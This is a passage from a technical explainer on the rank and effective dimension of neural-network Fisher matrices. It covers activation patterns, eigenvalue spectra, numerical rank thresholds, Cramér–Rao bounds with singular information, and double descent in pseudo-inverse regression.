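Depth can make the shortfall much larger. A chain of ten such layers, each with one unit, has 20 parameters, and the general bound is 11. But every function the chain can compute has at most one sloping piece between two flat ones, so the positions of the two bends and the heights of the two flat pieces describe it completely. The chain's functional dimension therefore never exceeds 4.

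Inactive units are another cause. Suppose a unit in the second or a later hidden layer has a negative bias and only negative incoming weights. Its inputs come from other ReLUs and are never negative, so its output is always zero. Its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are then null directions. If every parameter is equally likely to be positive or negative, a unit with 10 incoming weights has a 1 in 2,048 chance of meeting these conditions. For ten layers of width 10, the formula of Grigsby and colleagues gives at least a 4% chance that one or more such units exist. For twenty layers of width 20, the same lower bound is below 0.02%.

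### How activation patterns determine the rank

The activation pattern of a ReLU network records which hidden units are active on which inputs. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) proves that for a fixed set of inputs, the activation pattern determines the rank of the Jacobian at almost every parameter value. Apart from a set of zero volume, parameter space divides into finitely many open regions, and the pattern and the rank are both constant within each.

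One of their examples is f(x) = b·ReLU(ax + c) + d, where d is now the output bias, on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. This network has 4 parameters and one hidden unit, so the rank is at most 3:

| Inputs on which the hidden unit is active | Rank |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Only 0, or only 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 3 |
| All three | 2 |

If the unit is inactive on every input, only the output bias affects the predictions. If it is active on all three, it is still partly redundant, because the predictions lie on a straight line, which has two degrees of freedom. The rank is highest when the unit is active on exactly two of the inputs, because the three predictions can then vary independently.

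For the full functional dimension, the inputs can vary as well. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues showed that if one parameter setting can produce every activation pattern that another can, its full dimension is at least as high as the other's. They use a slightly restricted version of the full dimension, which avoids inputs on the boundaries between patterns. They also showed that enough random inputs will probably reach this dimension. Let p be the probability that a random input falls in the least likely activation region, and let m be the smallest number of well-chosen inputs that reach the full dimension. With n ≥ 2m/p random inputs, the probability of missing it is at most 4/(np).

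This guarantee is very weak for realistic networks because p is small. A first hidden layer of 30 units with 784 inputs typically divides the input space into 2³⁰ regions, about a billion, so p is below one in a billion. The theorem would then require trillions of inputs. In practice, a rank measured on random inputs is a lower bound on the full dimension. The two are known to be equal only when the measured rank reaches the upper bound, as it often does in the experiments of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues.

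Grigsby and Lindsey (2024), in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, describe the batch functional dimension as the local number of effective trainable parameters. They proved that, near almost every parameter setting, one can choose coordinates so that this number of them change the predictions on the batch and the rest leave the predictions exactly unchanged. The null directions of a ReLU network are therefore usually tangent to surfaces on which the training loss is constant.

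They also compare the functional dimension with a local version of the pseudodimension, a classical measure of capacity. The pseudodimension of a class of functions is the largest number of inputs for which one can set thresholds so that the functions lie above and below them in every combination. The persistent pseudodimension applies this idea to arbitrarily small neighbourhoods of one parameter setting. For networks with one output, Grigsby and Lindsey proved that the functional dimension is a lower bound on the persistent pseudodimension at almost every setting, and they conjecture that the two are equal. A high functional dimension therefore implies high local capacity, but showing that a low functional dimension implies low capacity would require proving the conjecture or finding a good enough upper bound.

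### A few large eigenvalues among many small ones

The decomposition behind the theorem for smooth networks also indicates how large the eigenvalues are. In the tanh network with d = N = 50, if the inputs, weights and noise all have variance 1, the slope φ′(qᵢ) has a mean of about 0.61 and a variance of about 0.10. The first-layer block, which covers 2,500 weights, then has about 50 eigenvalues near 0.61²/50, or 0.007, in the directions that a linear network would have. The other 2,450 come from the variation in slope and average about 0.00004, roughly 180 times smaller. The 50 large eigenvalues make up 79% of the trace.

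The matrix therefore has nearly full rank, but a small amount of data informs only a few directions well. The table shows the approximate effective dimension of the block at z = 1, keeping only the leading terms of the decomposition and multiplying the matrix by the number of samples:

| Samples | Effective dimension | From the 50 large eigenvalues | From the other 2,450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 21 | 9 |
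| 1,000 | 130 | 44 | 86 |
| 10,000 | 560 | 49 | 510 |

With 100 samples, most of the effective dimension comes from the 50 large eigenvalues, but by 1,000 samples the small ones contribute most of it because there are so many of them. Even with four samples per weight, the effective dimension is less than a quarter of the rank.

*Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* derives the mean, the second moment and the maximum of the eigenvalues for networks of any depth with random weights, in the limit of large width. The analysis assumes independent Gaussian inputs. It also treats the forward-pass weights as independent of the backward-pass weights, a common approximation for random networks.

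A short calculation reproduces the results. Suppose the layer widths are proportional to n, the weights have variance proportional to 1/n, and there are M training inputs and one output. For large n, the squared length of the gradient ∇f(x) is close to An at every input, and the inner product of the gradients at two different inputs is close to Bn. The constants A and B depend on the depth, the activation function and the variances of the weights and biases.

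With unit noise, the sample Fisher matrix JᵀJ/M has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the smaller matrix JJᵀ/M. The smaller matrix has An/M everywhere on its diagonal and Bn/M everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is

λ_max = n(B + (A − B)/M),

and its eigenvector has equal entries for all M inputs. The other M − 1 eigenvalues are n(A − B)/M. The trace is An, while the number of parameters grows as n², so the average eigenvalue shrinks as 1/n and the largest one grows as n. With K outputs, there are K copies of this pattern. The paper's formulas agreed with the eigenvalues of simulated tanh, ReLU and linear networks, averaged over 100 random draws of the weights.

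For a ReLU network with n inputs, one hidden layer of width n, weights of variance 2/n and no biases, the constants are A = 2 and B = 1/π. At n = 1,000 the network has about a million weights. The eigenvalues sum to about 2,000, so their average is 0.002 and at most about 2,000 of them can be 1 or more. With many training inputs, the largest eigenvalue is about 320. The trace divided by the largest eigenvalue is then about 6.3, and this ratio does not grow with the width.

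The large eigenvalue arises because ReLU outputs are never negative, so raising all the outgoing weights together raises the prediction on every input by a similar amount. This gives the gradients at different inputs a shared component, and B measures its size. With an odd activation function such as tanh, mean-zero inputs and no biases, the shared component disappears and B = 0. The tanh example above therefore has 50 large eigenvalues of comparable size and no single dominant one. Its eigenvalues are also 50 times smaller than they would be with the scaling used here, because its weights have variance 1 and the formula for f contains the factors 1/√d and 1/√N instead.

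The mean and maximum eigenvalues only partly determine the shape of the spectrum. Pennington and Worah calculated the whole limiting distribution of the eigenvalues for networks with one hidden layer and random weights. They found that nonlinear networks are generally non-degenerate and better conditioned than linear ones, in agreement with the rank theorem of Seroussi and Zeitouni.

### Estimating the matrix and its eigenvalues

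The Fisher matrix of a model with a million parameters has 10¹² entries and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. If there are far fewer training outputs than parameters, JJᵀ is easier to work with, since it has one row for each output on each input. This matrix is the neural tangent kernel evaluated on the training inputs, and Grigsby and colleagues use its rank as an equivalent definition of the batch functional dimension.

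For larger problems, one can multiply the Fisher matrix by a vector without storing the matrix. The product Fv = JᵀC(Jv) takes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch of data. Repeated multiplication estimates the largest eigenvalue. Averaging vᵀFv over random vectors v with entries of ±1 estimates the trace, and the Lanczos algorithm uses a series of products Fv to approximate a histogram of the eigenvalues. The histogram is enough to estimate the effective dimension at a reasonable scale z, but not to find the exact rank, because eigenvalues of 0 and 10⁻¹² are indistinguishable in it.

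Estimating the expectation over outputs by drawing labels from the model introduces another source of error. Soen and Sun analyse two estimators. One averages the outer products of the score, and the other averages the Hessians of the negative log-probability. For smooth activation functions, both give the right matrix on average. The variance of every entry falls as 1/S, where S is the number of labels drawn per input, so the typical error falls as 1/√S.

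The score estimator keeps null directions exactly null, while the Hessian estimator can give them nonzero eigenvalues. In regression with one input, the score estimator equals the exact matrix multiplied by the average of ε²/σ², so its relative error is √(2/S), or 14% for S = 100 labels. The Hessian estimator equals the exact matrix minus a random multiple of the second derivatives of the prediction. In the two-parameter model f(x) = a·b·x at a = 2, b = 1 and x = 1, with unit noise, the exact eigenvalues are 5 and 0. With 100 labels, the average noise is typically about 0.1 in size, and the Hessian estimator changes the zero eigenvalue to roughly 0.08 or −0.08. Its estimated rank is therefore almost always 2, although the true rank is 1 and the estimator is unbiased.

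### Numerical rank and the choice of threshold

Rounding errors turn exact zeros into small numbers, so software has to treat every eigenvalue below some threshold as zero. If the spectrum has a wide gap, the choice hardly matters. In the tanh example there is no such gap among the small eigenvalues, because each one is proportional to the square of an outgoing weight, and these weights can be arbitrarily close to zero. The same approximation as before gives the following counts for the 2,500 first-layer weights:

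| Threshold, relative to the largest eigenvalue | Approximate numerical rank |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 460 |
| 0.001 | 1,680 |
| 0.0001 | 2,230 |
| 0.000001 | 2,470 |

The same matrix has a numerical rank of 50 at one threshold and 2,470 at another, so a reported rank means little without its threshold.

The default threshold in common software depends on the size of the matrix and the precision of the arithmetic. NumPy, for example, treats a singular value as zero if it is smaller than the product of the largest singular value, the longer dimension of the matrix and the machine precision. For a Jacobian with 60,000 rows and fewer columns, this threshold is about 0.7% of the largest singular value in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10⁻¹¹ of it in 64-bit arithmetic. Changing the number format alone can therefore change the measured rank.

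It is also better to compute the rank from the Jacobian J than from the Fisher matrix. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ are the squares of the singular values of J, so a singular value 10⁻⁹ times the largest becomes an eigenvalue 10⁻¹⁸ times the largest, which is smaller than the rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Ranks in trained networks

The theorems about random weights describe a network before training. They do not involve the labels, and they assume that the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs. Training makes the weights depend on both the inputs and the labels, and it can change which units are active. The large-width formulas for A and B therefore need not hold for a trained network. The rank theorem is about averages over Gaussian weights, so it does not rule out a much lower rank at the trained weights.

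Some features of the spectrum for networks with random weights also appear in practice. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* cites earlier experiments in which the Hessian of the loss had a few very large eigenvalues and many near zero. This Hessian is close to the sample Fisher matrix when a regression network fits its labels well.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured how the rank changes during training. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers of width 30 on 6,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, for 3,000 passes through the data. The network has 25,720 parameters, and rescaling limits its rank to 25,630. On 20,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, the rank fell from 25,630 early in training to 24,769 at the end. On the training images, the rank fell throughout training, even though the network classified all of them correctly from pass 120 onwards.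 The rank on 20,000 test images also fell, but more slowly.

A single unit in the first hidden layer that is inactive on every input would lower the rank by 814. The unit has 815 parameters (784 incoming weights, one bias and 30 outgoing weights), and rescaling already makes one direction in their space null. The loss of 861 on random inputs could therefore come from changes in very few units.

The ranks were also lower on real images than on random noise. Part of this difference is unrelated to training and comes from the many pixels near the edge of MNIST images that are black (zero) in every image. In this network, each such pixel makes 30 first-layer weights null directions on the images, while random noise gives every pixel a nonzero value. Black pixels cannot explain the fall in rank during training, because the images stayed the same. At almost every parameter value, the exact rank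 can change only if the activation pattern changes, but the measured rank can also fall because some singular values drop below the numerical threshold.

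## What a singular Fisher matrix implies for estimating from noisy data

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity. It is unbiased if its guesses average out to the true value over all possible datasets, whatever the true parameters are. The Cramér–Rao bound is a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimator. With one parameter and M independent samples, the variance is at least 1/(MF). With several parameters, the variance of an unbiased estimate of each parameter is at least the matching diagonal entry of F⁻¹/M.

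When the Fisher matrix is singular, people usually replace F⁻¹ with the pseudo-inverse F⁺. The resulting formula is correct for some quantities, but for others it gives a finite number even though no unbiased estimator exists.

### When an unbiased estimator can exist

Suppose that an estimator T, computed from M samples, has mean ψ(θ) for every θ. Differentiating this mean with respect to the parameters shows that the covariance between T and the total score of the samples is ∇ψ. For any direction v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

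(v·∇ψ)² ≤ Var(T) · M vᵀFv.

If v is a null direction, the right-hand side is zero for any finite variance, so v·∇ψ must be zero as well. A finite-variance estimator with mean ψ can therefore exist only if ψ does not change, to first order, along any null direction. In other words, ∇ψ must lie in the range of F, which consists of all combinations of the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. If it does, the choice of v that gives the strongest inequality leads to

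Var(T) ≥ (1/M) ∇ψᵀ F⁺ ∇ψ.

Stoica and Marzetta (2001), in *Parameter Estimation Problems with Singular Information Matrices*, derived the bound by a maximisation of this kind. They concluded that when the matrix is singular, a function of the parameters has no unbiased estimate with finite variance except under "highly restrictive" and generally artificial conditions. That description is fair for individual weights, but a model's predictions satisfy the conditions without any special arrangement.

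The model f(x) = a·b·x shows both cases. At a = 2, b = 1, with E[x²] = 1 and unit noise, the null direction is (2, −1). The gradient of the product ab is (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the null direction, and the bound on the variance is 1/M. The average of xᵢyᵢ over the samples is an unbiased estimator of ab, and it reaches this bound if and only if every x is 1 or −1. The gradient of a alone is (1, 0), which is not perpendicular to the null direction, so a has no unbiased estimator of finite variance. More directly, a = 4, b = 0.5 gives the same distribution of data, so any estimator of a has the same mean at both settings and cannot be unbiased at both.

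Using F⁺ regardless would give a "bound" of 0.04/M for the variance of a. This number also depends on the units. After substituting a = 10c, the same calculation gives 0.92/M for the variance of a, while the bound for ab stays at 1/M. *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I* (2017) traces this dependence to the Moore–Penrose inverse, whose definition requires a second metric (a way to measure lengths and angles in parameter space) that the data do not supply.

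The condition on the gradient can fail even where the parameter is identifiable. In the model y = θ³ + noise, with unit noise variance, every θ gives a different mean, but the Fisher information is 9θ⁴, which is zero at θ = 0. No estimator that is unbiased for all θ can have finite variance there. The cube root of the average of y still converges to the true value, but slowly at θ = 0. With a million samples, the average is typically off by 0.001 and its cube root by 0.1.

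The condition also doesn't guarantee that an unbiased estimator exists. For M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the Fisher information is positive, but the mean of any estimator is a polynomial in p. Since 1/p is not a polynomial, it has no unbiased estimator.

### The pseudo-inverse as a bound under constraints

The a·b·x problem arises in engineering when someone tries to recover a transmitted signal s and the channel's response h from the received signal alone. Doubling s and halving h leaves the received signal unchanged. The standard remedy is to transmit one symbol that the receiver knows in advance. This constraint removes the null direction and makes the Cramér–Rao bound finite again.

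The constraint affects the bound only through the directions in which the parameters can still move. If the columns of a matrix U span these directions, the constrained bound is U(UᵀFU)⁻¹Uᵀ/M. For a Fisher matrix of rank r with D parameters, a finite bound requires at least D − r independent constraints. For the linear network with 64 parameters and rank 48, this means at least 16 constraints. Constraints don't help if they still let the parameters move both ways along a null direction. For instance, knowing that a lies between 1 and 3 leaves the bound infinite at a = 2.

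Different constraints give different bounds. At a = 2, b = 1, and for M = 1, they are:

| Known in advance | Bound for a | Bound for b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a − b = 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 2a − b = 3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The last row contains the diagonal entries of F⁺. Li and Yeh (2011), in *An Interpretation of the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse*, prove that in general, among all constraints that remove only the null directions, the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest total variance. The best constraints fix the component of the parameters along the null directions and leave everything else free. A curved constraint with the same tangent, such as a² − b² = 3, gives the same bound. De Carvalho and Slock (2017), in *Cramér–Rao Bounds for Blind Multichannel Estimation*, written in 1999, reached the same result for the channel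 problem, where the customary bound depended on which coefficient the engineer treated as known.

The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest total variance, but not necessarily the smallest variance for each parameter. For example, fixing b gives b a variance of 0, which is below the 0.16 in the last row. Li and Yeh point out that the corresponding inequality between whole matrices is false in general.

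This reading justifies F⁺ as a benchmark, but it assumes information that the data cannot provide. Estimating a and b separately, for example, requires knowing a constraint such as 2a − b = 3 in addition to the data. De Carvalho and Slock accept this because they aim to compare algorithms in simulations where the true parameters are known.

### What bias can repair

An estimator can also avoid the problem by being biased. Let m(θ) be its mean and G the matrix of derivatives of m, with one row for each component of the estimate. Do and Lozano (2026), in *Cramer-Rao Bound for Arbitrarily Constrained Sets*, give the bound for any bias and any Fisher matrix:

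covariance ≥ G F⁺ Gᵀ/M,

provided that every row of G lies in the range of F. An unbiased estimator of all the parameters has G = I, which satisfies the condition only if F is invertible. A biased estimator satisfies it if its mean stays constant, to first order, along the null directions. Ben-Haim and Eldar (2009), in *On the Constrained Cramér–Rao Bound With a Singular Fisher Information Matrix*, prove that no finite-variance estimator with the given mean exists if the condition fails. They also show that biased estimators can reach the bound in problems where no unbiased estimator exists.

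Their example is linear regression with fewer measurements than weights. In the smallest case there is one measurement, y = w₁ + 2w₂ + ε, with unit noise. The Fisher matrix F has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), as in the two-parameter model. The pseudo-inverse solution is the estimator (0.2y, 0.4y), and its covariance equals F⁺. Its mean is the projection of the true weights onto the direction (1, 2). If the true weights are (1, 2), the estimator is correct on average. If they are (3, 1), which give the same distribution of y, its mean is still (1, 2).

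Ben-Haim and Eldar derive such estimators in two ways. The first assumes that the weights lie in a known subspace and requires the estimator to be unbiased there. The second drops that assumption and specifies the estimator's mean directly. The resulting estimator has the smallest mean squared error of any estimator with the same mean, but that error can still be large. With true weights (3, 1), the total variance is 0.2 but the squared bias is 5.

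Stoica and Marzetta had written that allowing bias does not significantly ease the difficulty. The two results are compatible, because a biased estimator can have finite variance only if it does not track changes along the null directions. Whether this restriction matters depends on what the estimate is for. If a model is used only for prediction, ignoring an intrinsic null direction does not, to first order, make its predictions worse.

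### The error of an unbiased predictor

Seroussi and Zeitouni apply the bound to predictions instead of parameters. A predictor is any rule, not necessarily a neural network, that takes the training set and a new input x̃ and returns a number. It is unbiased if, for every θ and almost every x̃, its average over training sets equals the true function value f(x̃). The error is the squared difference from f(x̃), averaged over training sets and new inputs. Comparing predictions with noisy labels instead would add σ² to the error.

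The derivation has four steps:

1. The predictor is unbiased, so its squared error at x̃ is its variance.
2. The quantity to estimate at x̃ is ψ(θ) = f(x̃), whose gradient is g = ∇f(x̃). If g lies in the range of F, the variance is at least gᵀF⁺g/M.
3. The gradient g does lie in the range for almost every x̃. Null directions of the population matrix have no first-order effect on the prediction, except on a set of inputs with probability zero, so g is perpendicular to all of them.
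4. The average of gᵀF⁺g over new inputs is the trace of F⁺E[ggᵀ], and E[ggᵀ] = σ²F. Since F⁺F is a projection onto the range of F, its trace is the rank.

The result is

error ≥ σ² · rank(F)/M.

An unbiased estimate has a variance of at least 1/(Mλ) along a direction with eigenvalue λ > 0, and the squared prediction error weights the squared error in that direction by σ²λ. The eigenvalue cancels in the product, so each such direction adds at least σ²/M to the expected squared prediction error, whether it barely affects the predictions or dominates them. The rank counts these directions equally, so it is the right measure of the effective number of parameters for unbiased predictors.

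### Why the sample matrix does not work

Step 3 relies on the population matrix, which averages over the same distribution that the new inputs come from, but the gradient at a new input need not lie in the range of the sample matrix. In the earlier linear regression with three weights and two training samples, nearly every new input has a component along the null direction of the sample matrix. If the training inputs are held fixed, no unbiased predictor exists for these new inputs. Using the pseudo-inverse gives a variance of zero for a new input that points exactly along the null direction, which wrongly implies that the data determine the prediction there perfectly.

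Step 4 also fails, because averaging over new inputs now involves the trace of the population matrix times the pseudo-inverse of the sample matrix, and this trace is generally not a rank.

Seroussi and Zeitouni avoid the problem because their definition of unbiasedness also averages over the training inputs. With three independent input variables of unit variance and two samples, the predictor x̃·(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)/2 is unbiased in this sense, because each product xᵢyᵢ has mean w. But it predicts poorly. For Gaussian inputs, its error is 2|w|² + 1.5σ², compared with the theorem's lower bound of 1.5σ².

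### Why learners of nonlinear networks must be biased

A linear network with 50 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 units and one output has a Fisher matrix of rank 50. With a noise variance of σ² = 0.2 and M = 1,000 samples, the bound is therefore 0.2 × 50/1,000 = 0.01. If the hidden units are tanh instead, the rank is about 2,500, so the bound is about 0.5.

An error of 0.5 is larger than the error of a predictor that learns nothing. If the inputs and weights have unit variance, the output of the tanh network has a variance of about 0.39, so a predictor that always outputs zero has an average error of about 0.39. This predictor is biased, but its average error is lower than that of any unbiased predictor.

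Ordinary linear regression, which ignores the hidden layer, does far better. The best linear approximation to the tanh network leaves a variance of about 0.03 unexplained, and estimating it from 1,000 noisy samples adds about 0.01, for a total error of about 0.04. An unbiased predictor would need at least 12,500 samples to reach the same error.

The gap widens as the input dimension d, the width and M grow in fixed proportion, which is the limit Seroussi and Zeitouni study. The rank then grows as d² and M only as d, so the bound for unbiased predictors grows without limit, while the error of always predicting zero stays at 0.39. They conclude that successful learning algorithms for large nonlinear networks must be biased. Preferring small weights and stopping training early are both biases in this statistical sense. The theorem does not identify which biases help or show that any unbiased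 predictor exists for a tanh network.

The rank in the bound is that of the Fisher matrix for the model that generates the data, because the predictor must be unbiased for every parameter setting of that model. The size of the learner does not affect the bound. If the data come from a linear function of 50 inputs and the predictor must be unbiased only for linear functions, the bound is 50σ²/M even for a network with a billion weights. The rank of a trained network's own Fisher matrix therefore gives no bound on that network's error unless its architecture also describes the source of the data.

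### Bounds for every predictor

To cover biased predictors, Seroussi and Zeitouni treat the true weights as random and use the van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the Cramér–Rao bound. The prior distribution of the weights contributes information of its own. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1/z, the matrix to invert is MF + zI in place of MF, and it is invertible for every positive z. In linear regression, averaging over new inputs as before gives

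average error ≥ σ² Σ λ/(Mλ + z) = (σ²/M) · N(z/M),

where N is the effective dimension. Once bias is allowed, the effective dimension at scale z/M takes the place of the rank. For the earlier example with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.01 and 0, and with z = 1, a single sample gives 2.41σ² instead of 4σ². With 100 samples, the two bounds are 0.035σ² and 0.04σ², so permission to be biased matters less as data accumulate.

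In a network with a hidden layer, the gradient depends on the weights, which makes the calculation harder. Seroussi and Zeitouni derive two bounds, each for a predictor that is given one of the layers. The bound B⁽¹⁾ assumes that only the output weights are known, and B⁽²⁾ assumes that only the first layer is known. A predictor that is given neither layer cannot do better on average, so both bounds apply to it. The tighter bound is the larger one, which can be either B⁽¹⁾ or B⁽²⁾.

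If the inputs and weights have unit variance, one can rewrite their formula for B⁽¹⁾ as

B⁽¹⁾ = ξ(1 − k/d),

where ξ is the square of the activation function's average slope, and k is the effective dimension of ξXᵀX/d at scale σ². The factor ξ is the variance of the linear part of the network's output, and 1 − k/d is the fraction of input directions that the data leave undetermined. Without noise, k is the smaller of M and d. The bound is then zero if there are at least as many samples as inputs, and ξ(1 − M/d) if there are fewer. The width of the hidden layer does not appear. B⁽²⁾ does depend on the width and has no equally simple form, since it comes from solving two coupled equations.

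These formulas hold for Gaussian inputs and weights, in the limit where d, the width and M grow in proportion. The number of weights then grows as the square of the number of samples, so a large enough network is always overparameterised. Seroussi and Zeitouni note that the available upper bounds on error for ReLU networks are useful in their setting only if M is much larger than the square of the width.

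The formulas give the following approximate values for the example with 50 inputs, 50 hidden units, 1,000 samples and σ² = 0.2:

| | Linear network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for unbiased predictors | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Lower bound for all predictors | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Error of linear regression | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Error of always answering zero | 1 | 0.39 |

For linear networks the bound is tight. The best possible predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, and its error equals B⁽¹⁾ in the limit. For the tanh network, the best possible error is only known to be between 0.01 and 0.04. The factor of 50 between the first two rows may therefore overstate how much a biased learner can gain, but linear regression already gains a factor of more than 12 over the bound for unbiased predictors.

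### Comparison with stochastic gradient descent

Seroussi and Zeitouni also compared their bounds with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a few samples at a time. A "teacher" network with random weights, 50 inputs and 50 hidden units generated the labels, with noise variances of 0.02 and 0.2. A "student" network with twice as many hidden units then trained on them for 100 passes, in batches of 5. They repeated this with sigmoid, tanh, linear and ReLU activations and a range of sample sizes. The baseline was a predictor that always returns the average training label. The theorem's assumptions don't cover the ReLU results.

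With Gaussian weights and a smooth, bounded activation, the error must stay above the bounds once the networks are large enough. The more informative test therefore used teachers with uniformly distributed weights of the same variance. In simulations, the bounds still seemed to hold for these teachers, and Seroussi and Zeitouni expect the proof to extend to other smooth weight distributions.

A trained network's error may exceed a lower bound because the training algorithm is poor or because the bound is far below any achievable error. For nonlinear networks, we can't tell which from the comparison alone, because nobody has a formula for the best predictor. The bounds are also averages over random teachers, so a learner whose biases suit a particular function can beat them on that function.

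For the same reason, a lower bound is not enough to rank models or predict their errors. A low rank removes one obstacle to accurate prediction, but it does not ensure that a given algorithm will predict accurately. For example, in linear regression with 50 Gaussian inputs and 51 training samples, the bound for unbiased predictors is 0.98σ², but ordinary least squares, which is unbiased, has infinite expected error.

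## Test error of the pseudo-inverse solution in linear regression

For the pseudo-inverse solution in linear regression, formulas exist for the test error itself, not just for a lower bound on it, even when there are more weights than samples.

Suppose that y = w·x + ε, with d weights, M training samples and noise variance σ². Let X be the data matrix and **y** the list of training labels. The pseudo-inverse solution is

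ŵ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ**y**.

The matrix XᵀX is the sample Fisher matrix multiplied by Mσ². If it is invertible, ŵ is the ordinary least-squares solution. If d is larger than M and X has rank M, infinitely many weight vectors interpolate the data (fit every training label exactly), and the pseudo-inverse gives one of them.

### The shortest weight vector that fits

Two interpolating weight vectors can differ only along null directions of the sample matrix. Since ŵ has no component along these directions, any other interpolating vector is ŵ plus a perpendicular vector, and is therefore longer. Gradient descent on the squared error also reaches ŵ if it starts from zero, because it never moves the weights along null directions. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues prove this in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) and note that ŵ is also the limit of ridge regression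 as the penalty goes to zero.

Setting the components of ŵ in the unseen directions to zero makes ŵ biased. In the earlier example with one measurement, y = w₁ + 2w₂ + ε, and true weights (3, 1), the mean of ŵ is (1, 2). Its predictions are correct on average at the training input (1, 2), but at the new input (1, 0) they average 1 instead of 3.

The result also depends on the units. If a change of units makes the second input ten times larger, the training input becomes (1, 20). The average prediction at (1, 0) then falls from 1 to about 0.01, although the data contain the same information.

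### The error for isotropic inputs

In the simplest case the inputs are isotropic: the d input variables are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Let γ = d/M be the number of parameters per sample and let r² = |w|² be the strength of the signal. Hastie and colleagues give the error in the limit where d and M grow with a fixed ratio:

- for γ < 1, error = σ²γ/(1 − γ)
- for γ > 1, error = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

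As before, the error is the squared difference from the true function and excludes the noise in new labels. The r² term is the bias. The training inputs span a random M-dimensional subspace, which contains on average a fraction M/d = 1/γ of the squared length of w, and the pseudo-inverse solution omits the component of w outside this subspace. The σ² term comes from noise in the training labels.

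With 100 samples and r² = 5σ², the formulas give the following errors, in units of σ². The last column is the lower bound for unbiased predictors, which is σ² times the population rank divided by M.

| Parameters | Sample rank | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total error | Bound for unbiased predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
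| 110 | 100 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 100 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 10 |

Always predicting zero gives an error of 5, so the fit with 110 parameters is much worse than this baseline and the fit with 1,000 parameters is slightly better. The best overparameterised fit has about 181 parameters and an error of 3.47. If the signal is no stronger than the noise (r² ≤ σ²), every overparameterised fit is worse than predicting zero.

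Rank alone does not determine how well a model generalises. The last three fits all have sample rank 100 and fit the training labels perfectly, but their test errors differ by a factor of three. As the population rank rises from 110 to 200 to 1,000, the test error falls and then rises.

### Why the error peaks

For isotropic inputs, the noise error is σ²/M times the sum of 1/λ over the nonzero eigenvalues λ of XᵀX/M. The population eigenvalues all equal 1, but the sample eigenvalues spread roughly between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)². With 90 parameters, they range from about 0.003 to 3.8. Their average is still 1, but the average of 1/λ is 10 because the smallest eigenvalues have large reciprocals. The pseudo-inverse divides by these eigenvalues, which magnifies the noise along their directions.

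The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about 0.002 with 110 parameters and about 4.7 with 1,000 parameters, where the largest is about 17. This is because 100 random vectors are close to perpendicular in 1,000 dimensions, while in 110 dimensions some combination of them nearly cancels out.

The spread of the sample eigenvalues also explains why the noise error at 90 parameters is 9σ² rather than 0.9σ². If these eigenvalues all equalled 1, like the population eigenvalues, the noise error would be 90σ²/100 = 0.9σ². With 10,000 samples instead of 100, the spread is small, and the bound (0.0090σ²) almost equals the error (0.0091σ²).

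The earlier unbiased predictor, which estimates w by the average of xᵢyᵢ, comes closer to the bound because it does not invert the sample matrix. For Gaussian inputs and 90 parameters, its error is 0.91r² + 0.9σ². When r² = 5σ², this equals 5.45σ², compared with 9σ² for least squares. However, the method requires knowing that the inputs are isotropic.

### Double descent

In 2019, Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As the number of parameters grows, test error first falls, then rises to a peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. The formulas for isotropic inputs produce the peak and the second descent. They don't produce the first descent because each value of d is a different problem, in which the regression already includes every relevant input.

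Adding inputs to a fixed problem gives a different curve. Suppose 1,000 independent Gaussian inputs contribute equally to a signal of 5σ², and the regression uses a subset of them. The signal in the unused inputs acts as extra noise. With 100 samples, the error is 5σ² with no inputs, rises without limit as the number of inputs approaches 100, and falls back to 5σ² at about 650. It is lowest, at 4.61σ², when the regression uses all 1,000.

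The test error also depends on the direction of the signal. Hastie and colleagues study a model in which a few hidden variables determine the labels and the inputs are noisy measurements of those variables, so each extra input adds information about them. For natural choices of the model's settings, the error falls throughout the overparameterised range and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many parameters per sample.

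### Degrees of freedom in ridge regression

Ridge regression removes the peak. With a penalty of z|w|², it replaces (XᵀX)⁺ with (XᵀX + zI)⁻¹. This multiplies the least-squares coefficient along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue s by s/(s + z). Coefficients along directions where s is much smaller than z, which magnify the noise most, therefore shrink almost to zero.

The sum of the factors s/(s + z) is the number of degrees of freedom of the ridge fit. This sum is also the effective dimension of XᵀX at scale z, and it equals the rank when there is no penalty. With 110 parameters, 100 samples and r² = 5σ², the best penalty is z = 22, which reduces the degrees of freedom from 100 to about 66 and the error from 10.45σ² to about 2.0σ². With 1,000 parameters, the best penalty reduces the error only from 4.61σ² to 4.59σ².

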